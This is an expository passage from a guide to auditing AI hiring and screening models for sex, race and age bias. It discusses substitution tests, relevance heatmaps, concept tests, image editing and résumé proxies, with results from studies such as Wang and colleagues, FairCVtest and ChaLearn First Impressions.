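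| Scorer | No name | "Emily" | "Ryan" | Occlusion score of "Emily" | Emily minus Ryan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 | 62 | 62 | −8 | 0 |
| Second | 70 | 69 | 73 | −1 | −4 |

The first scorer relies on the name, since deleting it changes the output, but it marks down every name equally, including Emily and Ryan. The second scorer's output hardly changes when the auditor deletes "Emily", yet it scores Emily four points below Ryan. An auditor who looked only at relevance would flag the first scorer and miss the second, even though only the second treats the two names differently.

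Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, asked the free versions of eight chatbots to rate three fictitious résumés from 1 to 100. Each résumé appeared under names that suggested a Black, Hispanic or white man or woman, and also with "Name Redacted" in place of a name. Some of the chatbots had a fast and a slow version. The table shows how the average ratings for the six groups differed from the rating of the redacted résumé.

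| Model | Résumé | Change from redacted version | Largest gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, fast | Human resources | +3.5 to +4.4 | 0.9 |
| DeepSeek, slow | Finance | −7.3 to −5.5 | 1.8 |
| Gemini, fast | Human resources | −14.9 to −3.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini, fast | Fraud prevention | −23.8 to −8.3 | 15.5 |

In the first two rows, having a name mattered far more than whose name it was. Webster interprets the last row similarly, as sensitivity to names in general, because all six groups lost points. But Hispanic women lost 23.8 points and white women lost 8.3, so swapping names would also reveal a large gap.

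A rating difference of zero can also be misleading. Grok's fast version gave every group the same average rating as the redacted résumé for the finance and human resources jobs. But it also gave the fraud résumé 92 for the human resources job, the same as the résumé written for that job. A model that gives nearly everyone the same rating will pass any substitution test, so an auditor should first check that the model rates suitable applicants higher than unsuitable ones.

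How the auditor removes a word can also affect the result. *COFT* (2026), which proposes a way to make language models' reasoning fairer, replaces an identity word with a mask that takes up the same number of tokens. Deleting the word would disturb the grammar and shift the position of everything after it. But *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* warns that a model's probabilities may be unreliable on text full of masks, which is unlike its usual input. Some of the changes in Webster's table could likewise come from the phrase "Name Redacted" itself.

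Swapping a term for another avoids leaving a blank, but the two terms must be comparable. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives the example of "Christians go to church", which needs two changes to become "Jews go to temple". On a résumé, changing "women's college" to "men's college" replaces an uncommon kind of institution with a much rarer one. If the score changes, the auditor can't tell whether the model reacted to sex or to an unusual phrase.

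### What else changes with the name

*Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that names can differ in cultural background, perceived social status and how often they appeared in the training data. If an auditor compares only one Emily with one Ryan, any difference in the model's output may be due to those particular names rather than the protected attribute. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) instead used 670 to 1,452 different full names for each combination of gender and ethnic group.

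In one study, researchers made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five language models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. The male versions had the higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. With GPT-4o-mini as the recruiter, the difference was $899.

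The male and female versions differed in name, title and pronouns, and also in stereotyped descriptions, such as "technical lead" for a man and "people manager" for a woman. Keita and colleagues measured the two effects separately on 300 résumés with four of the models. When the descriptions were identical, the male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the expert role. The male descriptions raised it in all four models in both roles. Where the researchers could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. An auditor who swapped the name and the descriptions together could measure the total effect but not how much of it was due to the name.

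Language models may also answer the same request differently each time, so Keita and colleagues repeated some identical prompts as a baseline. This variation can be large. In Webster's audit, the standard deviation of the slow Gemini model's ratings of one redacted résumé was 29.5% of their mean, so a five-point gap from a single swap would be very weak evidence that the model relies on the protected attribute.

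### Measuring how well relevance finds bias

Wang and colleagues measured how well relevance scores identify biased predictions by comparing the scores with the results of substitution tests. Their models detected hate speech in two collections of online comments, Civil Comments and Jigsaw. The comments mentioned Black or white people, women or men, or Christians, Muslims or Jews. The researchers excluded comments with slurs, because a slur is reasonable evidence that a comment is toxic. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa and prompted three larger models (Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B) to answer yes or no. They computed relevance scores using 16 variants of 11 explanation methods, though two of the methods worked on only some of the models.

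For each comment x and predicted class c, they kept the identity-word score with the largest absolute value, as described above, and called it sensitive token reliance:

reliance(x, c) = aⱼ\*, where j\* is the identity word j that maximises |aⱼ|.

Despite its name, this number comes from the explanation method, so it may not correctly show whether the model relies on the word, in the sense of "relies" used so far.

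They measured the bias of each prediction by its individual unfairness. Let f(x) be the probability of the predicted class, g the group that the comment mentions, k the number of groups, and x(g′) the same comment with the identity words of group g′. Then

IU(x) = | f(x) − [1/(k − 1)] × Σ f(x(g′)) |,

where the sum runs over the other groups. Suppose a model gives a comment about Black people a 70% probability of being toxic, and 64% when the comment is about white people. Its individual unfairness is 6 percentage points.

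With three groups, this measure can miss a bias. For example, a model might give a comment a toxicity probability of 70% when it mentions Christians, 80% when it mentions Muslims and 60% when it mentions Jews. The average for the other two groups is 70%, so the comment about Christians has an individual unfairness of zero, although swapping in either of the other groups changes the probability by 10 points. The measure also has no sign, so an average of 3 points could mean that a model always favours one group by 3 points, or that it favours each of two groups half the time. An audit of a hiring tool should therefore report signed differences too.

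### Detecting biased predictions

Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness separately for each group and predicted class, then averaged the absolute values. This table gives some of the results for race on Civil Comments. "Mean" and "L2" are the two ways of combining the numbers that represent a token.

| Method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.66 | 0.26 |
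| Occlusion, signed | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Attention weights | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| Gradient, L2 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input, L2 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.21 | 0.02 |

Occlusion and the L2 scores did well across models and types of bias. The means did much worse, which Wang and colleagues think is because a mean depends on getting the direction of each contribution right. Even the best correlation on Qwen3-4B, 0.32, is modest and accounts for only about 10% of the variation in unfairness. On BERT, a correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44%.

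The scores were still useful for choosing which predictions to check. The researchers took 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B on comments about race and flagged the half with the highest gradient L2 scores. Average individual unfairness was 5.02 points in the flagged half and 0.09 in the other, so an auditor with time to check only 2,000 comments could have covered about 98% of the total unfairness by checking the flagged ones.

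The researchers compared this with asking a language model whether racial bias or stereotypes had influenced each prediction. Qwen3-4B, judging its own predictions, flagged only 86 of the 4,000, and these were less unfair on average (0.065 points) than the rest (2.59). GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, flagged 399, which averaged 4.42 points against 2.35 for the rest and accounted for about 17% of the total unfairness. The judges did somewhat better when they had to name the five words that most influenced the prediction and the researchers looked for identity words among them. For Qwen3-4B, predictions flagged this way averaged 3.55 points and the rest 1.49.

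Gradient scores may succeed partly because they separate uncertain predictions from confident ones, which may have little to do with race. When a model is almost certain of its answer, the probability curve is nearly flat, so every word has a small gradient and no swap changes the probability much. When the model is unsure, the gradients and the effects of swaps are both larger. To check for this, an auditor could compare the identity word's score with the scores of ordinary words in the same text.

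The most faithful explanation method isn't necessarily the best at detecting bias. Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking the words that each method ranked highest and measuring how far the model's output fell. On BERT, DecompX had the best result, 16.08, but its correlation with unfairness was only 0.40. Absolute occlusion scored 0.79 on the masking test but had the highest correlation with unfairness, 0.66. The masking test covers every word in a comment, whereas the bias test covers only the identity words.

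### Choosing the fairest model

An employer comparing several screening models might pick the one with the lowest relevance on identity words. Wang and colleagues tried this with seven versions of each fine-tuned model and four of each prompted model. Most versions included some attempt to reduce bias. They ranked the versions by average absolute reliance on identity words, measured on up to 500 comments, and checked the ranking against individual unfairness on the test set. As a baseline, they ranked the versions by individual unfairness on the same small set of comments.

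No explanation method consistently matched the baseline, which ranked the prompted versions perfectly. Wang and colleagues suggest that attempts to reduce bias also change how a model's relevance scores behave, so a score of 0.05 may accompany a large swap effect in one version and a small one in another. Comparing two comments within one version avoids this problem.

Neither approach could predict which version would have similar error rates across groups. One way to reduce bias is to add copies of the training comments with the groups swapped. For BERT, this cut average individual unfairness on race from 3.17 to 0.50 points. But the difference between the two racial groups in how often the model missed toxic comments grew from about 10 to 18 points. A model can therefore come close to passing the substitution test while its error rates become more unequal across groups.

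### Models trained to lower relevance on identity words

Developers can also use relevance scores during training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the usual training loss:

L = L(task) + α × L(debias),

where L(debias) is the average relevance of the identity words and α sets the strength of the penalty. When they used integrated gradients with BERT, average individual unfairness on race fell from 3.64 to 2.90 points, and accuracy fell by about one point. Several other methods also reduced bias with little loss of accuracy.

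This creates a problem for an auditor, because the training might lower the relevance scores without removing the bias. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the detection test on BERT models they had trained in this way to reduce racial bias. Occlusion and most L2 scores detected the remaining bias about as well as before. Attention scores got much worse at detecting it, especially on models trained with a penalty on attention, and integrated gradients also got worse when the penalty used gradients. An auditor should therefore ask which explanation method the developer used in training and choose a different kind. The experiment only covered models trained to be fairer, so the results may not hold when a developer is trying to hide a bias.

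### Human readers

In practice, a person may read the explanations instead of sorting applications by a score. Wang and colleagues showed annotators 48 comments related to race, with relevance scores from either three signed or three unsigned methods. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how easy each explanation was to interpret and how much the prediction seemed to depend on racial bias. The researchers then correlated the bias ratings with individual unfairness.

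| Method | Correlation with unfairness | Ease of interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, absolute value | 0.433 | 2.920 |
| Attention weights | 0.402 | 2.256 |
| Occlusion, signed | 0.342 | 2.780 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.254 | 2.518 |
| Gradient × input, L2 | 0.123 | 3.179 |
| Gradient × input, mean | −0.078 | 2.439 |

The annotators found gradient × input with the L2 norm easiest to interpret, but it hardly helped them find bias. Attention weights were the hardest to interpret but among the most helpful. Four of the six annotators said the unsigned explanations helped them more than signed ones. With only 48 comments, the small difference between the two versions of occlusion could easily be due to chance.

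### From comments to résumés

Hate-speech detection differs from hiring in ways that probably make the test easier. Wang and colleagues selected comments that mention a group, so every text had an identity word to examine. That word is often part of what the comment is about, whereas a résumé may reveal the applicant's sex only through a first name. The test for gender worked almost as well when the researchers examined only five pronouns instead of 222 words per gender. But applicants rarely refer to themselves as "he" or "she", and the proxies that remain on a résumé without a name need a separate test. Wang and colleagues got similar results on 1,000 tweets in a sentiment task, but they did not test a hiring model.

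Occlusion also has an advantage in this comparison because it closely resembles the test used to judge it. Occlusion measures how much the output f(x) changes after masking the identity word, and individual unfairness measures how much it changes after replacing that word, so the two numbers should usually be similar. Gradient scores involve no such edit, so their correlations of 0.50 on BERT and 0.32 on Qwen3-4B are more informative, even though they are lower.

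If an auditor already knows which words to swap, swapping them takes less computation than calculating relevance scores, because it needs only one extra run of the model per application. An auditor of a hiring tool should therefore swap the names on all the applications and use relevance scores only for terms that have no natural counterpart, such as "women's college", or that the auditor might not have thought to list, such as "husband".

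## Testing models that read faces, photographs and video

A portrait has no single marker of sex or race that an auditor could change on its own, the way they can swap only the name on a résumé. The signs are spread across the skin, hair, jaw and clothes. Image audits therefore usually start with a heatmap of relevance scores, and the auditor then has to work out what the highlighted pixels mean.

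### Relevance by region

Nobody can study ten thousand heatmaps one by one. The auditor instead marks the face, hair, clothing and background in each portrait, by hand or with segmentation software, and adds up the relevance in each region. If Rₚ is the relevance of pixel p, then

share of region r = Σ |Rₚ| over the pixels in r / Σ |Rₚ| over all pixels.

A large region collects more relevance just by being large, so it helps to divide its share of the relevance by its share of the pixels. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a similar ratio to follow a network as it learned the video game Breakout. Early in training, relevance concentrated on the ball and then on the paddle. Later it moved to the corners of the screen, where the network had learned to dig tunnels.

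For an invented set of portraits, the figures might look like this:

| Region | Share of pixels | Share of relevance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 25% | 40% | 1.6 |
| Hair | 10% | 25% | 2.5 |
| Clothing | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| Background | 40% | 20% | 0.5 |

The face has the largest share of relevance, but hair has the most for its size. If hair's ratio of relevance to area were much higher in women's portraits than in men's, the auditor would have a good reason to test hair next. As with words, absolute scores don't show whether a region raised or lowered the model's output, so the auditor needs to total positive and negative relevance separately. The method also needs enough resolution to separate the regions. In a 14 × 14 Grad-CAM map, hair that fills a tenth of the picture covers only about 20 cells, and many of those would straddle the hairline.

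### Clustering heatmaps to find shortcuts

Checking chosen regions of an image only helps if the auditor has thought of the right ones. The standard example of an unexpected region comes from Lapuschkin and colleagues, who compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both recognized horses accurately. LRP heatmaps for the network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the older model highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source.

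The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly weakened the older model's "horse" output but barely changed the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the older model relied on the tag, as the heatmap had suggested.

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to find such shortcuts without reading every map. It computes a heatmap for every image of a class and groups similar maps by spectral clustering, a technique that uses the eigenvalues of a table of similarities. A large gap between successive eigenvalues suggests that the maps fall into distinct groups. A person then looks at examples from each group. The horse maps fell into four groups: horse and rider, a tag on upright pictures, a tag on wide pictures, and hurdles or other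 riding equipment.

SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed sound. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the others at the borders. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. People had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing the shortcut. In a hiring tool, the same analysis might show that a model bases its scores on a photo studio's logo, or on the black bars beside a video recorded on a phone.

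Clustering relevance maps is much less likely to reveal a preference for men, because it compares where relevance falls in each image, and most portraits have the face in the same place. A model that rewarded a square jaw could produce nearly the same map for everyone.

### Where the relevance is and what the model used

A heatmap shows where in the picture the relevance lies, but not which property of those pixels affected the output. High relevance on the mouth may come from a smile, lipstick, or the shape of the lips, which carries information about sex.

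Suppose that one scorer adds 10 points for a smile and another adds 10 points for lipstick. An applicant who is smiling and wearing lipstick gets 70 from both:

| Picture | Smile scorer | Lipstick scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 70 |
| Mouth covered | 60 | 60 |
| Lipstick removed | 70 | 60 |
| Smile removed | 60 | 70 |

Occlusion gives the mouth a score of 10 in both cases, so the two heatmaps are identical. Only the last two rows distinguish the scorers, and they require editing one property at a time. A sharper heatmap would not distinguish them either, because a smile and lipstick occupy the same pixels.

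This ambiguity affects published findings too. Escalante and colleagues describe a study of networks that infer personality from video, in which the face provided most of the useful information and the networks mainly analysed the eyes, nose and mouth. One would expect this result from a model that reads expressions, but also from one that recognises sex or age.

### Race in medical scans

Sometimes it isn't even clear which parts of an image a model relies on. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, a task that radiologists generally thought impossible. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, which is 0.5 for guessing. On data from other hospitals, the AUC was 0.91 to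 0.99 for X-rays and 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans. For mammograms it was 0.81.

Gichoya and colleagues could not find the cue that the models used to predict race. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build gave no more than 0.65. An earlier version of the study, *Reading Race* (2021), reports that the team, including four radiologists, reviewed a random sample of saliency maps (heatmaps) for mammograms and saw no pattern that could explain the predictions. When the researchers covered the regions that the maps highlighted, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67.

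They also divided chest X-rays into a 3 × 3 grid. Removing any one square had little effect on how well race could be predicted, and in most cases a single square predicted race almost as well as the whole image. Occlusion would therefore give every square a score near zero, as it did with the words "women's" and "sorority". An auditor could easily mistake the blank heatmap for evidence that the image held no information about race.

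*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a later study, used ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and held up less reliably elsewhere. The experiments suggest that the models inferred race from known confounders, meaning other characteristics that differ between racial groups. The X-ray result may therefore not hold for every kind of image.

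Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, which shows that the images contain information about it. A network trained to find pneumonia may or may not use that information. For employers, this means that blurring the most relevant part of an image does not make the rest neutral.

### FairCVtest: a face in place of a sex field

FairCVtest is a public testbed that lets researchers observe a hiring model extracting a protected attribute from a photograph. In *Bias in Multimodal AI*, Peña, Serna and colleagues (2020) generated 24,000 synthetic profiles, each combining a real person's face with 12 merits, such as education, experience and languages. They gave each profile a fair score, calculated as a weighted sum of its merits plus a little random noise, then lowered women's scores to create a biased set of targets.

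The scorer received each photograph as an embedding, a list of 20 numbers that summarised the face. The embedding came from a network trained to recognise individuals without sex or ethnicity labels. The researchers trained the scorer on 19,200 profiles and used it to pick the top 100 from the other 4,800, half of which were men's.

| Training scores | Inputs besides merits | Men in top 100 | Women in top 100 | Impact ratio |
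|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Sex and ethnicity fields | 51 | 49 | 0.96 |
| Biased | Sex and ethnicity fields | 87 | 13 | 0.15 |
| Biased | None | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
| Biased | Face embedding | 77 | 23 | 0.30 |
| Biased | Face embedding with sex and ethnicity removed | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |

The scorer could not reproduce the penalty from the merits alone, because the researchers had generated the merits without regard to sex. This was not true of the real résumés that Amazon's engineers used. Adding the face restored much of the bias. The same happened with ethnicity. When the targets favoured one ethnic group and the scorer saw faces, the three equally large groups took 53, 31 and 16 of the top 100 places.

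In this testbed, a face has nothing to do with merit, so any relevance assigned to it is a warning. Peña and colleagues measured outcomes and did not compute heatmaps, but an auditor could measure how much the face mattered by treating the 20 numbers that represent it as a single feature and calculating that feature's Shapley value. To find out whether sex was the reason, the auditor would still have to pair the same merits with other people's faces, using many faces from each group for the same reason that name tests use many names.

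*Human-Centric Multimodal Machine Learning* (Peña, Serna and colleagues, 2023) used an extended version of FairCVtest that added names and short biographies. When the hiring model was trained on biased scores, 72.9% of its top 1,000 applicants were men. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate classifier, to predict an applicant's sex from the hiring model's internal numbers. It was right 89.5% of the time. On a model trained on fair scores, it was still right 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing, even though only 51.9% of that model's top 1,000 were men. A probe can therefore find information that has hardly any effect on the output.

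Swati, Roy and Ntoutsi (2024), in *Exploring Fusion Techniques in Multimodal AI-Based Recruitment*, trained separate models on each type of input. The models trained on photographs showed the most extreme bias by sex and ethnicity. Combining all the inputs at an early stage gave predictions closest to the target scores, and Swati and colleagues recommend this for accuracy and fairness. But in the biased experiments the target scores already included the penalty, so matching them closely is not clearly desirable.

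### ChaLearn First Impressions

Real video adds speech and movement, and it comes with no fair scores to compare a model's scores with. The best-known public dataset is First Impressions, from the contest organiser ChaLearn. It has 10,000 clips, about 15 seconds each, from more than 3,000 YouTube videos of people talking to a camera. Around 2,500 online workers compared clips in pairs and chose which person seemed friendlier, better organised and so on, and which they would rather invite to a job interview. The organisers converted these choices into scores by fitting a Bradley–Terry–Luce model. In this model, the probability of choosing person i over person j is exp(sᵢ) / [exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)], and the fitted scores s are those that best match the workers' choices.

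Escalante and colleagues found that these labels differed by group. If a score above the mean counts as an invitation, 56.0% of women and 49.5% of men would be invited, as would 56.2% of Asian people, 53.9% of white people and 44.4% of African Americans. The impact ratio for African Americans was therefore 0.79, just under four-fifths, before any model was trained. Women's chances of an invitation peaked at ages 19 to 24 and then fell, while men's rose steadily through working age.

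In 2017 ChaLearn ran a contest to predict the interview score and explain the prediction. Only two of the 72 registered teams completed both parts. The most accurate system combined features of the face, the scene and the voice, and correctly classified 77% of test clips as above or below average. The system closely reproduced the age pattern for men. Among women it again favoured the young, though the peak moved to ages 25 to 32.

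The system's explanations did not reveal any of this. A separate decision tree took the five personality traits that the system had predicted, marked each as high or low, and turned the path to "invite" or "do not invite" into a sentence. One woman received an invitation because she seemed agreeable and not neurotic, traits the system had predicted mainly from her face. Sex and age could not appear in the explanation because the tree had no branch for them, but they could still affect the decision through the traits, since the workers had rated women as more extroverted (a correlation of 0.21) and more open (0.17). A panel of experts scored the explanations 3.58 out of 5 for offering relevant reasons, but reading an explanation cannot establish whether it matches the model.

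Another flaw in the dataset is that about 84% of the test clips came from a video that also supplied a training clip. A model could therefore do well partly by recognising the person. A heatmap would not reveal this, because the relevance would fall on the face either way.

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *AVI-Personality*, criticise First Impressions for using untrained raters, single adjectives in place of proper personality scales, and videos unrelated to interviews. Their replacement dataset has 3,876 answers from 646 people who applied for a fictitious traineeship, rated by trained psychologists and recruiters. Models that used sound and picture as well as words did only modestly better on this dataset than models that used words alone. On First Impressions, by contrast, the picture predicted the interview score better than the words did. If the gain from video is small in a realistic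 interview, an employer has less reason to accept the extra information about sex, race and age that comes with it.

### Bias in automated video interviews

A video model can become biased even when its training labels are not. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, recorded 511 students in mock interviews and had trained raters judge how hireable they were. They then trained a model on the students' words, voices and facial movements, without a gender field. The impact ratio between women and men was 1.0 when the top 10% were selected by the human ratings, but 0.70, in favour of women, when they were selected by the model's predictions.

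That ratio is based on few people. The published rates imply that about 36 women and 15 men were selected, and giving two of the women's places to men would raise the ratio to about 0.84. But the average scores also favoured women, by 0.11 standard deviations in the human ratings and 0.37 in the predictions. The predictions had a narrower range than the ratings, which may account for some of the increase. Booth and colleagues note that vocal pitch and other features of the voice often encode gender, and they had not removed these features. They also cite another mock-interview study in which the automated assessment favoured men, so the direction of the bias can't be assumed.

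A heatmap of the voice or face would show where a model found relevant information, but not what that information was. Leong, Roohr and colleagues (2019), in *To Trust, or Not to Trust?*, avoided this problem by having two people label each interviewee's sex, race, age, weight, attractiveness, accent and facial marks, as well as the room and the wall behind them. (The section on small input changes describes a commercial tool whose personality scores changed when a bookshelf was added to the background.) A model that had only these labels predicted whether an answer was rated above average about as well as a network that analysed the video. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.742, compared with 0.727 for the network.

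Because the features had names, LIME could show which traits affected a rating. For one answer that the model rated below average, "unattractive" added 14 percentage points towards the poor rating, while a typical American accent pushed 17 points the other way. However, these explanations describe the model built from labels, not the video network, whose predictions hardly agreed with any single label. The evaluation also favoured the model, because each person gave eight answers with identical labels and the same people appeared in training and testing, so an unusual combination of labels could identify someone. Leong and colleagues left open whether the result would hold for new interviewees.

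The vendor Aspiring Minds, part of SHL, reported more favourable results for its own models in *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal, 2020). The study used 5,845 videos from 810 jobseekers, mainly in India, Britain and the United States, and raters from several ethnic groups. Occupational psychologists chose which facial movements should count towards each social skill, and two of the three final models used only those movements and features of the voice. Nearly all differences in error between groups were below 20% of a standard deviation. The largest, 22.8%, was between racial groups in the model's ratings of confidence. After the lowest third of candidates were cut, the ratios between groups were all between 0.8 and 1.2.

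Singhania and colleagues calculated these errors against the raters' judgments. If the raters shared a preference for a certain kind of face or voice, a model that copied their judgments perfectly would have the same preference but no measured error. A diverse panel is less likely to share such a preference, but it still could.

Newer systems are designed to give reasons along with the score. *E-AVI* (2026) extracts observations from the words, sound and picture, timestamps each one, and lets users ask follow-up questions about them. This is more useful than a heatmap to a recruiter who wants to check a claim against the recording. But the scoring model also receives embeddings of the original material, so some of the score may come from information missing from the observations.

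### Testing for a concept

Concept-based tests look for a named property, such as a smile or long hair, inside the network. A common version is TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors":

1. Collect pictures that show the concept and pictures that do not.
2. Run them through the network and record the numbers, h, at one of its layers.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction v, at right angles to its boundary, represents the concept.
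4. For each applicant's portrait, calculate how fast the output f rises as h moves in that direction: S = ∇f(h) · v.
5. Report the share of portraits for which S is positive, and compare it with the shares for directions built from random sets of pictures.

For example, if a layer has two numbers, and v = (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. Because S is positive, adding a little more of the concept would raise this applicant's score. The first three steps amount to a probe like the one in FairCVtest. The fourth step measures whether the output responds to the information, which the probe could not do.

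The result depends on the example pictures. If most of the smiling examples are women, v will mix smiling with sex, and a penalty for women may look like a penalty for smiling. The auditor should therefore include equal numbers of smiling and unsmiling people within each sex, age group and race. Even then, S describes a tiny step inside the network that may not correspond to any real photograph.

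### Editing the face

An edited photograph is closer to a substitution test. Image generators can encode a portrait as a list of numbers z and rebuild it as a picture G(z). Moving z along a direction v that stands for sex or age gives a new picture of what looks like a similar person. The effect on the screening model is

Δ = f(G(z + αv)) − f(G(z)),

where α sets the strength of the edit. Both terms use rebuilt pictures because the rebuilding itself may change the score. Suppose an original portrait of a man scores 70, the rebuilt version 68 and the version edited to look like a woman 63. The difference due to the edit is −5, not −7.

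The edit may also change more than the auditor intended, which is a harder problem. A generator learns which attributes occur together in its training photographs. If older people in those photographs often wear glasses, making someone look older may add glasses. Changing a man into a woman may lengthen the hair, add make-up and make the person look ten years younger. The −5 is the combined effect of all these changes.

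An auditor can have people or separate classifiers label both pictures and list everything that differs. The auditor can also make the side changes on their own. If lengthening the man's hair lowers his score from 68 to 65, hair may account for 3 of the 5 points. The other 2 can be attributed to the rest of the edit only if the effects add together, and the penalty in the small résumé scorer earlier shows that they may not.

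Some side changes are relevant to a test for sex bias. Glasses that appear by accident are noise, but long hair is a proxy for sex, and a model that gives lower scores for it will harm women more often than men, however it treats the rest of the face. The auditor should report the effect both with hair held fixed and with hair allowed to change, just as a name test can separate the effect of a name from that of the gendered descriptions that came with it.

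If a tool takes a still photograph alongside a résumé, an auditor can swap in photographs of many real people instead of using generated images. Video is harder because the face has to move with the speech. Leong and colleagues suggest showing human raters an avatar that copies the interviewee's expressions but not their appearance. An auditor could adapt this by putting the same performance on avatars of different sexes, races and ages, though a screening model might score any avatar strangely if it was trained only on real people.

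## Proxies, and how correlated features share relevance

An employer can remove names and photographs before a model scores the applications, but the rest of a résumé may still reveal the applicant's sex or ethnicity. Such proxies make relevance scores harder to interpret. A large score on an ordinary word such as "netball" is evidence of bias only if the word signals a protected attribute. When several features carry the same information, a relevance method can divide the credit among them in more than one way.

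### What anonymisation leaves behind

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about gender and ethnicity remains on résumés without names. They had a language model write one résumé for each of 100 job descriptions from Singapore. They then made 40 versions of each résumé, all with the same qualifications, by adding four lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. These lines suggested that the applicant was a Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian man or woman.

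Language models could identify the intended group from these 4,000 résumés almost perfectly. Their F1 scores were 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for sex. People did about as well, with scores of 1.00 and 0.96 in a test with 32 working professionals. Tan and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash with only some of the lines present:

| Lines on the résumé | F1 for ethnicity | F1 for sex |
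|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The languages listed on a résumé were enough to predict ethnicity, since a résumé that listed Tamil almost certainly belonged to the Indian group. Sex became gradually easier to predict as the researchers put the other lines back. Activities improved that prediction the most, but they might have improved it less if the researchers had put hobbies back first.

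*Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) distinguishes simple proxies, which are single features, from complex proxies, which are sets of features that together reveal the attribute. Here, languages are a simple proxy for ethnicity, and the other three lines are a complex proxy for sex. Deleting those three lines one at a time could miss their joint effect, as it did with "women's" and "sorority", so an auditor should also delete all three together.

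Eighteen language models then judged the résumés. In one test, each model compared a résumé containing the four lines with the same résumé without them. For jobs that men and women hold in roughly equal numbers, the Chinese versions won 64.8% of these comparisons, with ties counting as half a win. The Caucasian versions won 60.8%, the Malay versions 59.3% and the Indian versions 58.0%. All four figures are above 50%, so the extra lines helped every group, and the evidence of bias is the gap of about 7 points between the highest and lowest groups. When the models instead scored each résumé separately, men ranked above women within all four ethnic groups. Asking the models for a short reason before their verdict did not reliably shrink the gaps.

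Some of the added lines may be relevant to the job. A robotics club, which appears in two of the male sets, could suggest technical skill. Tan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with four models, adding only the language line. The Chinese versions won most often with every model, though the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 points with Mistral Small to 13.3 with GPT-5 mini. None of the jobs required a particular language, but the models may have been rewarding Mandarin as a useful skill in a city where about three-quarters of residents are Chinese. The effect on Malay and Indian applicants would be the same either way.

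### A neutral word that signals sex

Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotyped markers, so their results show what models can do with strong signals, not how often such signals occur. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) added only a name. They gave language models 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company, paired each with 40 German and Turkish names, and asked for a résumé for each pairing, which produced 1,200 résumés per model.

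The researchers then deleted the names and neutralised gendered job titles. For example, "Beraterin" (a female consultant) became "Berater", and both "Fachmann" and "Fachfrau" (a male and a female specialist) became "Fach-mann/-frau". They trained a simple classifier to predict from the remaining words whether the original name was male or female. It was right 88% of the time on résumés by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 83% on those by GPT-4o-mini and 67% on those by Qwen3-8B, compared with 50% for random guessing.

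The most consistent clue to gender was "Fachkraft", a formally neutral word for a specialist. The language models used it more for applicants with female names, and GPT-4o-mini tended to use "Fachmann" for men. Merging "Fachmann" with "Fachfrau" did not remove the signal, which was in the choice between that pair and "Fachkraft". Ethnicity was much harder to recover. The classifier performed at chance on résumés by GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B, and its best result was 57%, on résumés by a larger Qwen model. The contrast with Singapore suggests that auditors have to look for proxies separately in each language and labour market.

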